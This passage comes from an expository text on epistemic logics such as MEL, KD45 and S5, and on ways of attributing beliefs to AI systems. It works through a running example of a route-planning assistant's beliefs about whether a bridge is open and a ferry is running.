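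Operators can also appear inside a network's own list, if the network has beliefs about someone else's beliefs. An early method for encoding modal logic used a separate network for each possible world and connected the networks according to a fixed accessibility relation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense report that researchers have not agreed on how to define the encoding map for such logics, especially when the network has to learn the relation.

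### Can a mapping read anything into a network?

Both methods require someone to decide which pattern of activity stands for "the bridge is open". Kisby and colleagues assume that people agree on this, and acknowledge that how to reach agreement is a major unresolved empirical question.

If the choice of i is completely free, a network can believe anything. When a network has a single stable state x, we can define i(x) as M_L for any consistent list L, and the network then encodes L by definition. For example, the three-unit network has one stable state with the sign input held on and the notice off. If we mapped that state to {w3}, the network would believe that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, although it has no unit for the ferry.

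Odense and d'Avila Garcez trace the problem to Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton, under a suitable matching of states. The 2025 restatement adds John Searle's version, in which the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. If a wall can run WordStar, we learn nothing about a brain or a network by saying that it implements a given computation.

One reply is to restrict the map. Neurons-as-atoms ties each statement to one neuron, so it cannot attribute a view about the ferry to a network that has no ferry neuron. Other restrictions could require that small changes in the network's state produce only small changes in the interpretation, or that updates never lower a statement's truth value.

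These restrictions remove the wildest readings but still leave too many. The definition of neurons-as-atoms does not require "on" to mean "true". If we reverse the labels on all three units, the same network encodes p ↔ (r ∨ ¬n), so it believes that the bridge is open whenever there is no closure notice. The reversed map is as orderly as the original, and we cannot tell from the connections alone which is right.

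Philosophers of mind have proposed further constraints, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense review. One is that the relations among a system's physical parts must match those among the parts of the computation, which is true of the reversed reading. A second is that the states must also carry information about the outside world. The reversed reading fails this test, because the sign unit comes on exactly when the sign reads "open". A third is that the computation must help the system achieve something. The assistant gets drivers across the river by sending them to the bridge when the bridge unit is on, which makes sense only if "on" means "open". d'Avila Garcez and Odense prefer encodings that affect how well a network learns its data, but concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for an encoding to be relevant.

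In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a mapping and tests for it. They run a network in many situations and let each neuron stand for the set of situations in which its activation is positive. To measure how strongly a neuron supports a statement, they weight each situation by e raised to the neuron's activation there, then take half the logarithm of the factor by which this weighting changes the odds of the statement.

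For example, suppose there are eight equally likely situations, four with the bridge unit on (activation 1) and four with it off (activation 0), and the bridge is open in three of the "on" situations and one of the "off" situations. The odds that the bridge is open rise from 1 to (3e + 1)/(e + 3), or about 1.60, and the strength is about 0.24. If the bridge were open in two situations of each kind, the strength would be 0, and there would be no reason to read the unit as p.

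They then tested the mapping by changing activations and checking the output. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the digit shown and pushed their activations the opposite way. For every digit except 1, this always changed the network's answer. Getting the network to give a specific wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits. There would be no reason to expect either result from an arbitrary mapping chosen to fit one stable state. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the answer in the way the mapping predicts, though it comes from a task in which every image has one of ten labels.

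Hornischer and Leitgeb also ask that the structure of the interpretation match the structure of the data. For beliefs, such a test has to allow for mistakes, because if a modeller rejected every mapping on which the network is ever wrong, no network could have a false belief. In the example with eight situations, the bridge unit is on in one situation where the bridge is closed. A modeller who reads that unit as p because of how it behaves across all eight situations can count this one as an error by the network.

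## Writing an interpreter's attributions with an operator

An outside interpreter needs to be able to write that the assistant has no view about the ferry, which a plain list cannot express. The interpreter also needs a way to record what they have yet to find out about the assistant. Banerjee and Dubois designed MEL to meet both needs. It adds a belief operator to ordinary propositional logic but allows far fewer formulas than KD45. Like KD45, it assumes closure, which is the hardest assumption to defend for a real system.

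### Two levels of formula

The lower level of MEL is the plain language of p, q, "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". On the upper level, the smallest formulas are lower-level formulas with the operator in front, such as B_s p or B_s(p ∨ q). The only other upper-level formulas are those we get by negating these and joining them with the same connectives.

| Formula | Allowed in MEL? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
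| B_s(p ∨ ¬q) | yes | the operator applies to a plain formula |
| ¬B_s q ∧ ¬B_s ¬q | yes | it joins two negated belief formulas |
| p ∧ B_s q | no | p stands outside any operator |
| B_s B_s p | no | one operator stands inside another |

An upper-level formula is true or false at a belief state E, not at a world. With φ for any plain formula and Φ and Ψ for upper-level ones, the rules are:

- B_s φ is true at E if φ is true in every world in E.
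- ¬Φ is true at E if Φ is not true at E.
- Φ ∧ Ψ is true at E if both Φ and Ψ are.

These rules explain both restrictions. The set {w1, w2} does not specify which of the four worlds is real, so p on its own has no truth value there. The set also does not specify what the assistant believes about its own beliefs, so B_s B_s p has no truth value either. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, argue that neither restriction is a loss if we are concerned only with beliefs and do not want to model introspection.

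In *Possibilistic vs. Relational Semantics for Logics of Incomplete Information*, Banerjee, Dubois and Godo also object to the accessibility relations that MEL leaves out. These relations let an agent's belief state vary from world to world, so each world has to determine what the agent believes as well as the facts. But a person who has not seen how a tossed coin landed is normally in the same state of mind whichever way it landed, and a vocabulary for describing coins may have no words for states of mind. The objection is fair in the example with one assistant and one river. It has less force in the example with Yann and Alice, because the modeller deliberately uses two worlds with the same facts about the coin that differ only in what Alice believes.

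### Counting belief states

We can measure how much a formula reveals about the assistant by counting in how many of the fifteen belief states it is true.

| Formula | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| B_s p | 3 | {w1}, {w2}, {w1, w2} |
| ¬B_s p | 12 | all the others |
| B_s(p ∨ q) | 7 | every non-empty subset of {w1, w2, w3} |
| B_s p ∨ B_s q | 5 | {w1}, {w2}, {w3}, {w1, w2}, {w1, w3} |
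| B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q | 6 | {w1}, {w3}, {w1, w3}, {w2}, {w4}, {w2, w4} |

In two states, {w2, w3} and {w1, w2, w3}, B_s(p ∨ q) is true but B_s p ∨ B_s q is false. In both, the assistant believes that there is some way across the river, but has no view on whether the bridge is open or whether the ferry is running. It could tell a driver that the trip is possible, but not whether to take the bridge or the ferry. With "and" there is no such difference, since B_s(p ∧ q) and B_s p ∧ B_s q are both true only in {w1}.

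The last formula in the table, B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q, means that the assistant has a view about the ferry. An interpreter might learn this from a log which shows that the assistant looked up the ferry's status but does not show the result. Six candidates for E remain, and the interpreter cannot choose between them. The "or" therefore expresses the interpreter's ignorance, not the assistant's. An assistant undecided about the ferry would be in one of the other nine states.

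An interpreter's information about the assistant is thus the family of belief states that the evidence has not eliminated. Banerjee and Dubois (2009), in *A simple modal logic for reasoning about revealed beliefs*, prove that a single MEL formula can express any such family. Fifteen states form 2^15 = 32,768 families. The empty family corresponds to a contradiction, which leaves 32,767 positions an interpreter could be in, while consistent lists of plain formulas can distinguish only fifteen.

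Dubois and colleagues give a recipe for writing the formula. To single out one belief state, we state what the assistant believes and then deny that it believes anything stronger. For {w1, w2} this gives

B_s p ∧ ¬B_s(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬B_s(p ∧ ¬q)

or, more simply, B_s p ∧ ¬B_s q ∧ ¬B_s ¬q. For a family with several members, we write one such formula for each and join them with "or".

### Deriving beliefs that the system has not revealed

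MEL has the axioms of propositional logic, applied to upper-level formulas, and two axioms from KD45. The assistant believes ψ if it believes both φ and φ → ψ (axiom K), and it never believes both a formula and its negation (axiom D). A further axiom, necessitation, gives B_s φ for every tautology φ of ordinary propositional logic, such as q ∨ ¬q.

The logic's only rule is modus ponens, which derives Ψ from Φ and Φ → Ψ. Axiom D excludes the empty set, at which every formula B_s φ would be true. Necessitation is narrower than in KD45, where it also applies to theorems that contain B_s and so produces nested formulas. Axioms 4 and 5 are absent because they require nesting.

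The system is sound and complete, which means an interpreter can prove a formula from some premises exactly when the formula is true at every belief state where all the premises are true. We can therefore check any proof by counting.

Suppose the interpreter collects three pieces of evidence about the assistant, none of which mentions whether it thinks the bridge is open.

| Evidence | Premise | Belief states left |
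|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | 15 |
| The assistant says that the ferry never runs while the bridge is open. | B_s(p → ¬q) | 7 |
| The log shows that it looked up the ferry's status. | B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q | 4 |
| It removes a service from its map when it believes that the service is not running, and the ferry is still on the map. | ¬B_s ¬q | 1 |

The one remaining state is {w3}, so the assistant believes that the bridge is closed. The proof goes like this:

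1. The last two premises give B_s q.
2. (p → ¬q) → (q → ¬p) is a tautology, so the assistant believes it, by necessitation.
3. From this and the first premise, K gives B_s(q → ¬p).
4. From steps 1 and 3, K gives B_s ¬p.

MEL is meant for inferences of this kind. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as a way for one agent to infer beliefs that another agent holds but did not reveal.

### Someone else's beliefs

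The original application has two agents, A and B. In *On the relation between possibilistic logic and modal logics of belief*, Banerjee, Dubois and colleagues explain that A builds a file on B, mainly from B's testimony. The file typically contains what B has said it believes (B_s φ), what B explicitly has no view about (¬B_s φ ∧ ¬B_s ¬φ), and questions on which A knows that B has a view but not which one (B_s φ ∨ B_s ¬φ). MEL originally stood for "meta-epistemic logic", because A's state of information is about B's.

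Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that MEL is for reasoning about another agent's beliefs, not one's own. They assume that an agent is aware of what it believes. On that assumption, the assistant can always answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the ferry is running. Its file on itself would then be complete, leaving only one belief state. An interpreter's file is usually incomplete. In the example above, it still left four candidates after two pieces of evidence.

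The disjunction B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q is useful on its own only in an incomplete file. If the assistant said it about itself, the assistant would in effect be saying, "I have a view about whether the ferry is running, but I don't know what it is."

We can see the problem in KD45, which can express beliefs about one's own beliefs. Suppose B_s(B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q) is true. In KD45 the assistant's beliefs about its own beliefs are always right, so either B_s q or B_s ¬q must be true. If B_s q is true, axiom 4 gives B_s B_s q, and likewise for B_s ¬q. So the assistant cannot believe that it has a view on q without also believing that it has a particular one. An interpreter t can, since B_t(B_s q ∨ B_s ¬q) is consistent with ¬B_t B_s q ∧ ¬B_t B_s ¬q.

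The argument depends on the assistant being aware of its own beliefs. If it were not, the odd sentence could be true of it, and it would have to study itself as an outsider does.

### Saying that the system is wrong

MEL cannot express the investigator's finding that the bridge was closed but the assistant believed it was open, because the formula ¬p ∧ B_s p contains the plain formula ¬p. Banerjee, Dubois and Godo therefore extend the language to MEL+, which allows plain formulas next to belief formulas but still forbids nesting belief operators.

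MEL+ evaluates formulas at a pair (w, E), where w is a candidate for the real world and E is a candidate for the assistant's belief state. A plain formula is true at the pair if it is true in w, and B_s φ is true if φ is true in every world in E. The axioms stay the same. The assistant can be mistaken because w need not be in E.

Four worlds and fifteen belief states make sixty pairs. The formula ¬p ∧ B_s p is true in six of them, which combine w3 or w4 with {w1}, {w2} or {w1, w2}. If the investigator has learned nothing about the ferry or the assistant's view of it, she is left with these six pairs.

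An interpreter who considers the assistant infallible can add the truth axiom, B_s φ → φ. This gives MEL++, which requires w to be in E and leaves 32 of the 60 pairs. The interpreter can then use the assistant as a source of information about the river, because B_s p implies p. Banerjee and colleagues also mention the opposite attitude, in which A mistrusts B and tries to exploit B's mistakes.

It is more realistic to trust a route-planning assistant on some subjects and not on others. We can do this in MEL+ by adding single instances of the truth axiom as premises. If the assistant has a reliable feed about the bridge, the interpreter can assume B_s p → p and B_s ¬p → ¬p but nothing similar about the ferry. These premises remove the twelve pairs in which the assistant is wrong about the bridge, leaving 48.

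The truth axiom distinguishes knowledge from belief, but it cannot be stated or denied in MEL. Banerjee and colleagues therefore conclude that we can read MEL's operator as either "believes" or "knows".

### Beliefs about beliefs

To write that the assistant has beliefs about beliefs, we have to nest the belief operator, which KD45 allows. For a single agent, every formula of KD45 is equivalent to one without nesting, as Banerjee and colleagues note. For example, B_s B_s p is equivalent to B_s p, and B_s ¬B_s p is equivalent to ¬B_s p. Among formulas without nesting, MEL+ has the same theorems as KD45, and MEL++ has the same theorems as S5.

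Nested formulas reduce in this way only because KD45 assumes that the assistant is always right about its own beliefs. Suppose an assistant does not believe the bridge is open but mistakenly believes that it has this belief. The formula for this case, ¬B_s p ∧ B_s B_s p, is a contradiction in KD45. To make it consistent we have to give up axiom 5, and then we need an accessibility relation again, because a single set E cannot represent such a mistake.

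Nesting is also necessary with two agents. If u is the driver, B_s B_u p means that the assistant believes the driver believes the bridge is open. No formula without nesting is equivalent to it, because the assistant may be wrong about the driver.

### The assumption that the system draws every conclusion

In the example with three pieces of evidence, the interpreter concluded that the assistant believes the bridge is closed. The proof assumed that the assistant inferred "if the ferry is running, the bridge isn't open" from "if the bridge is open, the ferry isn't running", and then applied the result. MEL guarantees these steps through K and necessitation, but nobody observed the assistant taking them.

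Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, divides it into two parts: the agent believes every tautology and every consequence of its beliefs. He adds that an agent with inconsistent beliefs would have to believe everything, since everything follows from a contradiction. Axiom D avoids this by ruling out inconsistent beliefs. But if the assistant tells one driver that the bridge is open and another that it is closed, and the interpreter records both B_s p and B_s ¬p, no belief state satisfying D fits the file.

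Omniscience looks harmless only when there are few basic statements. Two give four worlds, which anyone can think through quickly, but a city's bridges, ferries and tunnels could easily require forty, which give more than a trillion. The assistant's database may contain enough to settle whether some route satisfies every closure notice and weight limit, but finding the answer may still take a lot of work.

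In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) hold that an agent believes what it can see to be true without conscious effort, given what it has learned. Most people who can say whether 12 is a prime number would also say that they knew the answer before anyone asked. But most people have to work out whether 97 is prime, and they come to believe the answer only then.

Weakening the logic easily removes omniscience, but a weak enough logic also loses inferences that any competent agent makes. In Kaplan and Schubert's example, a person who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs surely also believes that Fido is a dog, yet many weakened logics cannot predict this. In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc rejects most proposed solutions for a similar reason. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*,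 calls the problem doubly challenging because the agents in a model should be moderately good at logic without being omniscient.

### Explicit and implicit belief

One remedy is to use two operators. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts from an agent's belief base, a possibly infinite list of formulas. The agent explicitly believes every formula on the list, and implicitly believes every formula that follows from the list together with the common ground, the information all the agents share. Let △_s φ stand for explicit belief, and keep B_s φ for implicit belief.

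Lorini's worked example has two agents, and it carries over to the river with a small change. The assistant's list contains p and △_u p, so it holds that the bridge is open and that the driver explicitly believes so too. The driver's list contains only p. It is common ground that the ferry never runs while the bridge is open, p → ¬q. Then:

- △_s p is true, and △_s ¬q is false, because ¬q is not on the assistant's list.
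- B_s ¬q is true, because ¬q follows from p and the common ground.
- B_s B_u ¬q is true, because the assistant can work out what follows for the driver.

Lorini defines the situations the assistant considers possible as those that fit the common ground and make everything on the assistant's list true. The standard semantics starts from possible worlds instead, and he complains that nobody can tell where they come from.

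The operator △_s also lets the language express a difference between belief bases that a belief state does not capture. The formula △_s ¬q is true of the base {p, ¬q} and false of {p, p → ¬q}, although both give E = {w2}.

Explicit belief is not closed under anything, so an agent with p ∧ q on its list need not have p on it, or even q ∧ p. △_s is therefore suitable for describing what a database contains, but too literal for describing what a competent reasoner believes. Implicit belief is still omniscient. Lorini (2019) proves in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* that the formulas valid for it are exactly those valid in the standard semantics with no restriction on the accessibility relation. So K and necessitation hold, but axioms 4 and 5 do not, since an agent's list need not include formulas about what is on the list. With the two operators, an interpreter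 can record what the assistant has stored and what it is committed to, but not which of the unstored consequences it has actually drawn.

### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige's deduction model addresses that question by giving each agent its own rules of inference. As Kaplan and Schubert describe it, an agent consists of a set of base beliefs and a set of rules, and it believes everything it can derive from those beliefs with those rules. Each rule must be computable and take a fixed number of premises. The rules do not have to be complete, so the agent can fail to believe things that follow logically from its beliefs.

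Suppose the assistant's only rule is modus ponens. From the base {p, p → ¬q} it derives ¬q, as MEL predicts. From the base {q, p → ¬q} it derives nothing new. It believes that the ferry is running and that the ferry never runs while the bridge is open, but it does not believe that the bridge is closed, because it cannot contrapose the conditional. The interpreter took this inference for granted in the MEL proof. Such an assistant might still advise a driver to check the bridge.

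This model can also represent the assistant that contradicted itself, because a base may contain both p and ¬p. With weak rules, the agent need not believe every proposition as a result.

Kaplan and Schubert's main criticism is that a deduction structure cannot describe how an agent gives up beliefs. Learning something can only mean adding a sentence to the base. If an agent believes p and then learns ¬p, it ends up with both, and nothing in the model determines which one it would drop. The model also puts no limit on effort, so an agent that can apply modus ponens once counts as already believing whatever it could derive by applying it a million times.

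### Attribution by simulation

Kaplan and Schubert's own proposal is to ask what a copy of the system would conclude. They represent an agent by a belief machine, which has an internal state and two functions:

- ASK(S, φ) is "yes" if a machine in state S believes φ, and "no" otherwise.
- TELL(S, φ) is the state that the machine moves to when it receives φ in state S.

ASK must always return an answer in finite time. The machine covers only the inferences the agent makes automatically. If the agent works something out by slower reflection, the result goes into the machine through TELL and counts as a new belief.

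Their rule for attributing beliefs uses S_0, the state of a machine that has not yet received any information:

If s believes φ_1, …, φ_n, and ASK(TELL(S_0, φ_1, …, φ_n), ψ) = yes, then s believes ψ.

To apply it to the assistant, the interpreter starts a fresh copy, enters "the ferry is running" and "the ferry never runs while the bridge is open", and asks whether the bridge is closed. If the copy answers "yes", the interpreter may write B_s ¬p. If the assistant can only apply modus ponens, the copy has the same limit and will answer "no", so the interpreter avoids a mistake that MEL would have led to.

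The obvious worry is that the real assistant also has beliefs that the interpreter does not know about, and one of them might have stopped it from drawing the conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert prove that this cannot happen if the machine meets three conditions:

1. Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
2. Whatever the machine believes now, it could also have come to believe from S_0 through a finite series of inputs, each of which it accepts without giving up any belief.
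3. Such a series can come in any order, with the same result and still without the loss of any belief.

By condition 2, some series of inputs takes a fresh machine to everything the assistant believes. If we append to that series the premises known to the interpreter, nothing changes, by condition 1, because the assistant already believes them. By condition 3, we can move those premises to the front. The machine then draws the interpreter's conclusion before it receives the other inputs. None of those inputs removes a belief, so the machine still holds the conclusion at the end.

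A machine that jumps to conclusions and later withdraws them does not meet these conditions. One example is the three-unit network from the previous section, in which a closure notice overrides the "open" sign. The network never loses a belief if the notice comes before the sign, but in the reverse order it loses p, so condition 3 fails. An interpreter who knows about the sign but not the notice would run the simulation, get "yes", and wrongly conclude that the network believes the bridge is open. Kaplan and Schubert suggest treating simulation as a rule of thumb when it is not strictly sound, for example when the interpreter's machine only resembles the agent's.

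### Is omniscience harmless in artificial agents?

Aucher considers omniscience harmless in artificial agents because a machine that reasons in his decidable logic will eventually reach every consequence. But the time this takes matters more than his argument suggests, because a driver waiting at a junction needs to know what the assistant will say now. Aucher proves that deciding validity in his logic is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. By Kaplan and Schubert's standard, an agent that could find out by tomorrow whether a route exists does not believe today that it exists.

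The argument doesn't apply to a language model either, because a language model does not run on Aucher's axioms. It would apply if the assistant passed its facts to a separate theorem prover and relied on the answers, but then the consequences would be available to the combined system, not to the language model.

An interpreter can test closure directly on a small scale by taking the same state of the assistant each time and asking separately whether it believes p, p → ¬q, and ¬q. The answers can form eight patterns of "yes" and "no", and MEL excludes three of them.

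| B_s p | B_s(p → ¬q) | B_s ¬q | Possible in MEL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes, at {w2} |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes, at {w1, w2} |
| no | yes | yes | yes, at {w2, w4} |
| no | yes | no | yes, at {w2, w3, w4} |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | yes, at {w1, w2, w3, w4} |

In the second row, the assistant accepts both premises but not the conclusion, which is the failure most people would look for. The failures in the other two rows are easier to overlook. If the assistant believes that the ferry is not running, it should also accept that the ferry is not running if the bridge is open, because a conditional with a true second half is true. A language model might well reject that sentence, since "if" in everyday English often suggests a connection between the two halves. In that case the interpreter has probably translated the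 sentence badly, and its rejection is weak evidence against closure.

Passing such a test shows that the assistant makes some one-step inferences. It is weak evidence about conclusions that take twenty steps, for the same reason that knowing about twelve is weak evidence about 97.

Simulation looks more promising, because Kaplan and Schubert assume that all agents have the same belief machine, and they point out that this would be accurate for identically constructed artificial agents. An engineer can run a second copy of a language model with the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee that the three conditions hold. A language model reads its input in order, so reordering or repeating facts changes the input and may change the answer. The engineer should therefore enter the premises in several orders, repeat some of them, and add facts that the real assistant is likely to have. If the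 model samples its answers at random, the same input can produce "yes" once and "no" the next time, so ASK is no longer a function. A logic of graded belief, such as the one Dubois and colleagues build on MEL, may then fit better.

Until such checks succeed, an interpreter who uses MEL should mark which attributions came from observation and which were derived using K and necessitation. In the example with three pieces of evidence, B_s ¬p is derived. Attributions of non-belief need the same care. Someone who has established B_s(p → ¬q) and ¬B_s ¬q can prove ¬B_s p in MEL, and so conclude that the assistant does not believe that the bridge is open. But the assistant may believe that the bridge is open without having drawn the conclusion about the ferry, and so keep sending lorries to the bridge.

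## Translating between the two languages

If the assistant's own list contains p, an interpreter writes B_s p. Translating a plain fact only means adding or removing a belief operator. The translation is less obvious when a sentence already contains one, such as "if I believe that the bridge is open, then it is open". The assistant has to accept this sentence about itself, but an investigator standing at the closed bridge can see that it is false. Aucher's 2010 paper gives an exact rule for translating such sentences and a logic for the reasoner's side of the translation.

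### Internal models with several agents

With one agent, an internal model is just a belief state E. If there is also a driver, the assistant has beliefs about the driver's beliefs, so each world in its model must specify what the driver believes as well as the state of the bridge and the ferry. Aucher calls such a world a multi-agent possible world.

Let Y be the modeller, who is one of the agents, and let R_j(w) be the set of worlds that agent j considers possible in world w. A multi-agent possible world is a finite model with one marked world w, its root, from which we can reach every other world by following the accessibility relations. These relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, as in KD45. There are two further conditions:

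1. R_Y(w) = {w}.
2. For every agent j other than Y, and every world v, w is not in R_j(v).

An internal model is a finite collection of multi-agent possible worlds that have no worlds in common. Its set of roots, W_a, plays the role of E. At a root, B_Y φ is true if φ is true at every root. Everything else has its usual truth condition.

If Y supposes that a particular multi-agent possible world is correct, then by condition 1 only its root can be the real world. The other worlds in it only represent what the other agents believe.

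Condition 2 keeps the modeller's own uncertainty out of those beliefs. Suppose the assistant's only root is w1, which is also the only world the driver u considers possible. The assistant believes that the ferry is running, so B_s q is true at w1, and therefore so is B_u B_s q. If the assistant then becomes unsure about the ferry and adds w2 as a second root, B_s q becomes false at w1, and so does B_u B_s q. The driver's belief about the assistant has changed, although he has learned nothing. Condition 2 prevents this by giving the driver separate copies of the worlds he considers possible.

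Aucher also gives a more compact version, which drops both conditions and links the roots directly, so that R_Y(w) = W_a for every root w. This is an ordinary KD45 model in which we mark the worlds that Y considers possible. He proves in his thesis that the two versions are equivalent, and the proofs below use the compact one.

A formula is internally valid if it is true at every root of every internal model. It is externally valid if it is true at the actual world of every external model, which makes it a theorem of KD45 for all the agents.

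### The logic Int

The language is the same from both standpoints and includes the operator B_Y, so the modeller can state her own beliefs as well as the facts. The internal logic, Int, has two axiom schemes and one rule.

| Name | Principle | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| T | B_Y φ → φ | If I believe that the bridge is open, it is open. |
| I-E | every theorem of KD45 for all the agents | The driver does not believe both that the bridge is open and that it is closed. |
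| MP | from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ | From "the bridge is open" and "if the bridge is open, the ferry isn't running", infer "the ferry isn't running". |

T is the truth axiom, restricted to the modeller. It holds because internal validity concerns only the roots, and Y considers every root possible. Aucher means a strong kind of belief, like your belief in a theorem after you have proved it and checked the proof several times. No such axiom holds for the driver, because the assistant may think he is mistaken.

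I-E covers the tautologies of propositional logic and the laws of belief that apply to everyone. One such law is B_u(B_u p → p), which means that the driver, like the assistant, takes his own beliefs to be true.

Int lacks the general rule of necessitation, by which every agent believes every theorem. With that rule, we could derive B_u(B_s p → p) from B_s p → p, which means that the driver trusts the assistant about the bridge. A logic should leave open whether he does. Omitting the rule affects only theorems that depend on T. If φ is a theorem of KD45, then so is B_u φ, and by I-E both are theorems of Int. For the modeller, necessitation still holds as a derived rule, since Aucher proves that φ is a theorem of Int exactly when B_Y φ is.

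### The correspondence theorem

Aucher's main result connects the two kinds of validity:

φ is internally valid if and only if B_Y φ is externally valid.

The easiest way to prove it is to show that if one side fails, so does the other.

Suppose first that φ is not internally valid. Then some internal model has a root w at which φ is false. Taking w as the actual world turns this internal model into an external one. At w, Y considers all the roots possible, including w, so B_Y φ is false at w and therefore not externally valid.

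Now suppose that B_Y φ is not externally valid. Then some external model has an actual world w_a at which B_Y φ is false, so φ is false at some world v in R_Y(w_a). Keep the worlds in R_Y(w_a) and any worlds reachable from them, and delete the rest. Because R_Y is transitive and Euclidean, Y considers exactly the worlds in R_Y(w_a) possible from each of them, so what remains is an internal model with those worlds as its roots. The truth of φ at v depends only on worlds reachable from v, and we have kept all of those. So φ is false at a root, and is not internally valid. (Internal models have to be finite, but any formula that fails in a KD45 model also fails in a finite one.)

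A program can therefore test whether a formula is internally valid by putting B_Y in front of it and running a prover for KD45.

There is also a version for single models. Take any external model with actual world w_a, and extract Y's internal model from it as in the second half of the proof. Then:

φ is true throughout Y's internal model if and only if B_Y φ is true at w_a.

"Throughout" means at every root. Both sides require φ to be true at every world in R_Y(w_a), so they cannot come apart.

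*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* proves the same equivalence for knowledge. Anne can use this equivalence to work out that, unless she phones Bob first, she cannot count on him to reach under the doormat for her key, because "the key is there" is not true throughout his model.

We translate a formula out of an internal model by putting a single belief operator in front of the whole formula, not in front of its parts.

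| True throughout the assistant's internal model | True at the actual world of the external model |
|---|---|
| p | B_s p |
| p ∨ q | B_s(p ∨ q), which does not imply B_s p ∨ B_s q |
| ¬B_s q | B_s ¬B_s q, which KD45 reduces to ¬B_s q |
| B_u p | B_s B_u p, which does not imply B_u p |

### The closed bridge from both sides

Suppose again that the actual world is w3, where the bridge is closed, and that the assistant considers only w1 and w2 possible. At w3, B_s p is true and p is false, so B_s p → p is false.

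The assistant's internal model has the roots w1 and w2. The bridge is open in both, so p, B_s p and B_s p → p are true throughout. The assistant has no view about the ferry, so B_s q is false at both roots, which makes the conditional B_s q → q true throughout as well.

The conditional B_s φ → φ is true everywhere in the model for every formula φ, because φ is true everywhere if it is true at every root, and B_s φ is false everywhere if φ is false at some root.

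The investigator can agree that the assistant has to accept the conditional. By the translation rule, she writes this as B_s(B_s p → p), which is true at w3 and is a theorem of KD45. The proof has two cases. If the assistant believes p, it also believes the weaker formula B_s p → p. If it does not believe p, then by axiom 5 it believes ¬B_s p, which implies B_s p → p, so it believes the conditional in this case too. The investigator accepts B_s(B_s p → p) but rejects B_s p → p, so she and the assistant disagree about the conditional itself, not about logic.

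### Why a lone reasoner gets S5

If Y is the only agent, Int is S5, because I-E gives KD45 for Y, T adds the truth axiom, and the derived rule of necessitation applies to every agent. The models then contain only roots, each accessible from all of them, so they are standard models for S5. Aucher notes that Isaac Levi proposed S5 as the logic of "full belief" from the reasoner's own standpoint.

An assistant that reasons in S5 can still be wrong, even though many computer scientists use S5 as a logic of knowledge. The truth axiom holds in the assistant's internal model for any E, including one that leaves out the actual world. Consider a second assistant with the belief state {w3, w4}. It believes that the bridge is closed, and it too can prove "if I believe that the bridge is closed, it is closed". Both assistants reason correctly in S5, but one of them is wrong about the bridge. An engineer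 who finds that a system obeys S5 has therefore learned how it treats its own beliefs, but not how often they are true.

### The Moore sentence

The two standpoints differ most visibly on the Moore sentence, p ∧ ¬B_s p. According to *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026), G. E. Moore first noticed that asserting such a sentence is absurd, Wittgenstein named the paradox, and Hintikka brought it into epistemic logic.

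*Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) points out that the absurdity disappears if we change "I do not believe it" to "he does not believe it" or "I did not believe it", or put "suppose that" in front of the sentence. An ordinary contradiction, such as "the bridge is open and not open", remains a contradiction after any such change.

In KD45, the assistant cannot believe the sentence p ∧ ¬B_s p. If it did, it would believe both halves, so B_s p and B_s ¬B_s p would both hold. From B_s p, axiom 4 gives B_s B_s p. The assistant would then believe both B_s p and its negation, which axiom D forbids.

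Yet the sentence can be true at a world in the assistant's own model. Aucher therefore distinguishes two notions of satisfiability:

- A formula is positively satisfiable if it is true at one or more roots of some internal model. There is a situation in which Y does not reject it.
- A formula is negatively satisfiable if it is true at every root of some internal model. There is a situation in which Y believes it.

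For plain formulas the two notions coincide, because if p is true at one root, it is true at every root of a model with only that root. They differ for the Moore sentence. If E contains all four worlds, then p is true at w1 and B_s p is false, so the Moore sentence is true at w1. It is true at some root in nine of the fifteen belief states, those where the assistant has no view about the bridge. No belief state makes it true at every root, because if p is true at every root, so is B_s p. This also explains why "suppose that" removes the absurdity. An assistant with no view about the bridge can suppose that it is open, which means picking out w1 or w2, and note that it would then fail to believe something true.

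The assistant can even believe that at least one of two Moore sentences is true of it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that the disjunction (p ∧ ¬B_s p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬B_s q) is believable in KD45. If E = {w2, w3}, for example, exactly one of the two crossings is available and the assistant does not know which. The first disjunct is true at w2 and the second at w3, so the disjunction is true throughout E. Banning every formula that resembles a Moore sentence would stop the assistant from recording this ordinary state of ignorance.

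### Accepting p and accepting "if p, then I believe p"

An assistant that accepts "the bridge is open" is committed to "I believe that the bridge is open". The formula p → B_s p does not express this commitment, because it is not internally valid. When E contains all four worlds, p is true at w1 but B_s p is false there. An assistant with no view about the bridge should not accept "if the bridge is open, then I believe that it is open".

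The difference lies in two notions of consequence:

- ψ is a local consequence of φ if, at every root where φ is true, ψ is also true.
- ψ is a global consequence of φ if, in every internal model where φ is true throughout, ψ is also true throughout.

B_s p is a global consequence of p but not a local one. In global consequence, a premise is something the reasoner has accepted, while the antecedent of a conditional may hold at only some of the roots. An outside observer would express the step from accepting p to accepting B_s p as B_s p → B_s B_s p, which is axiom 4.

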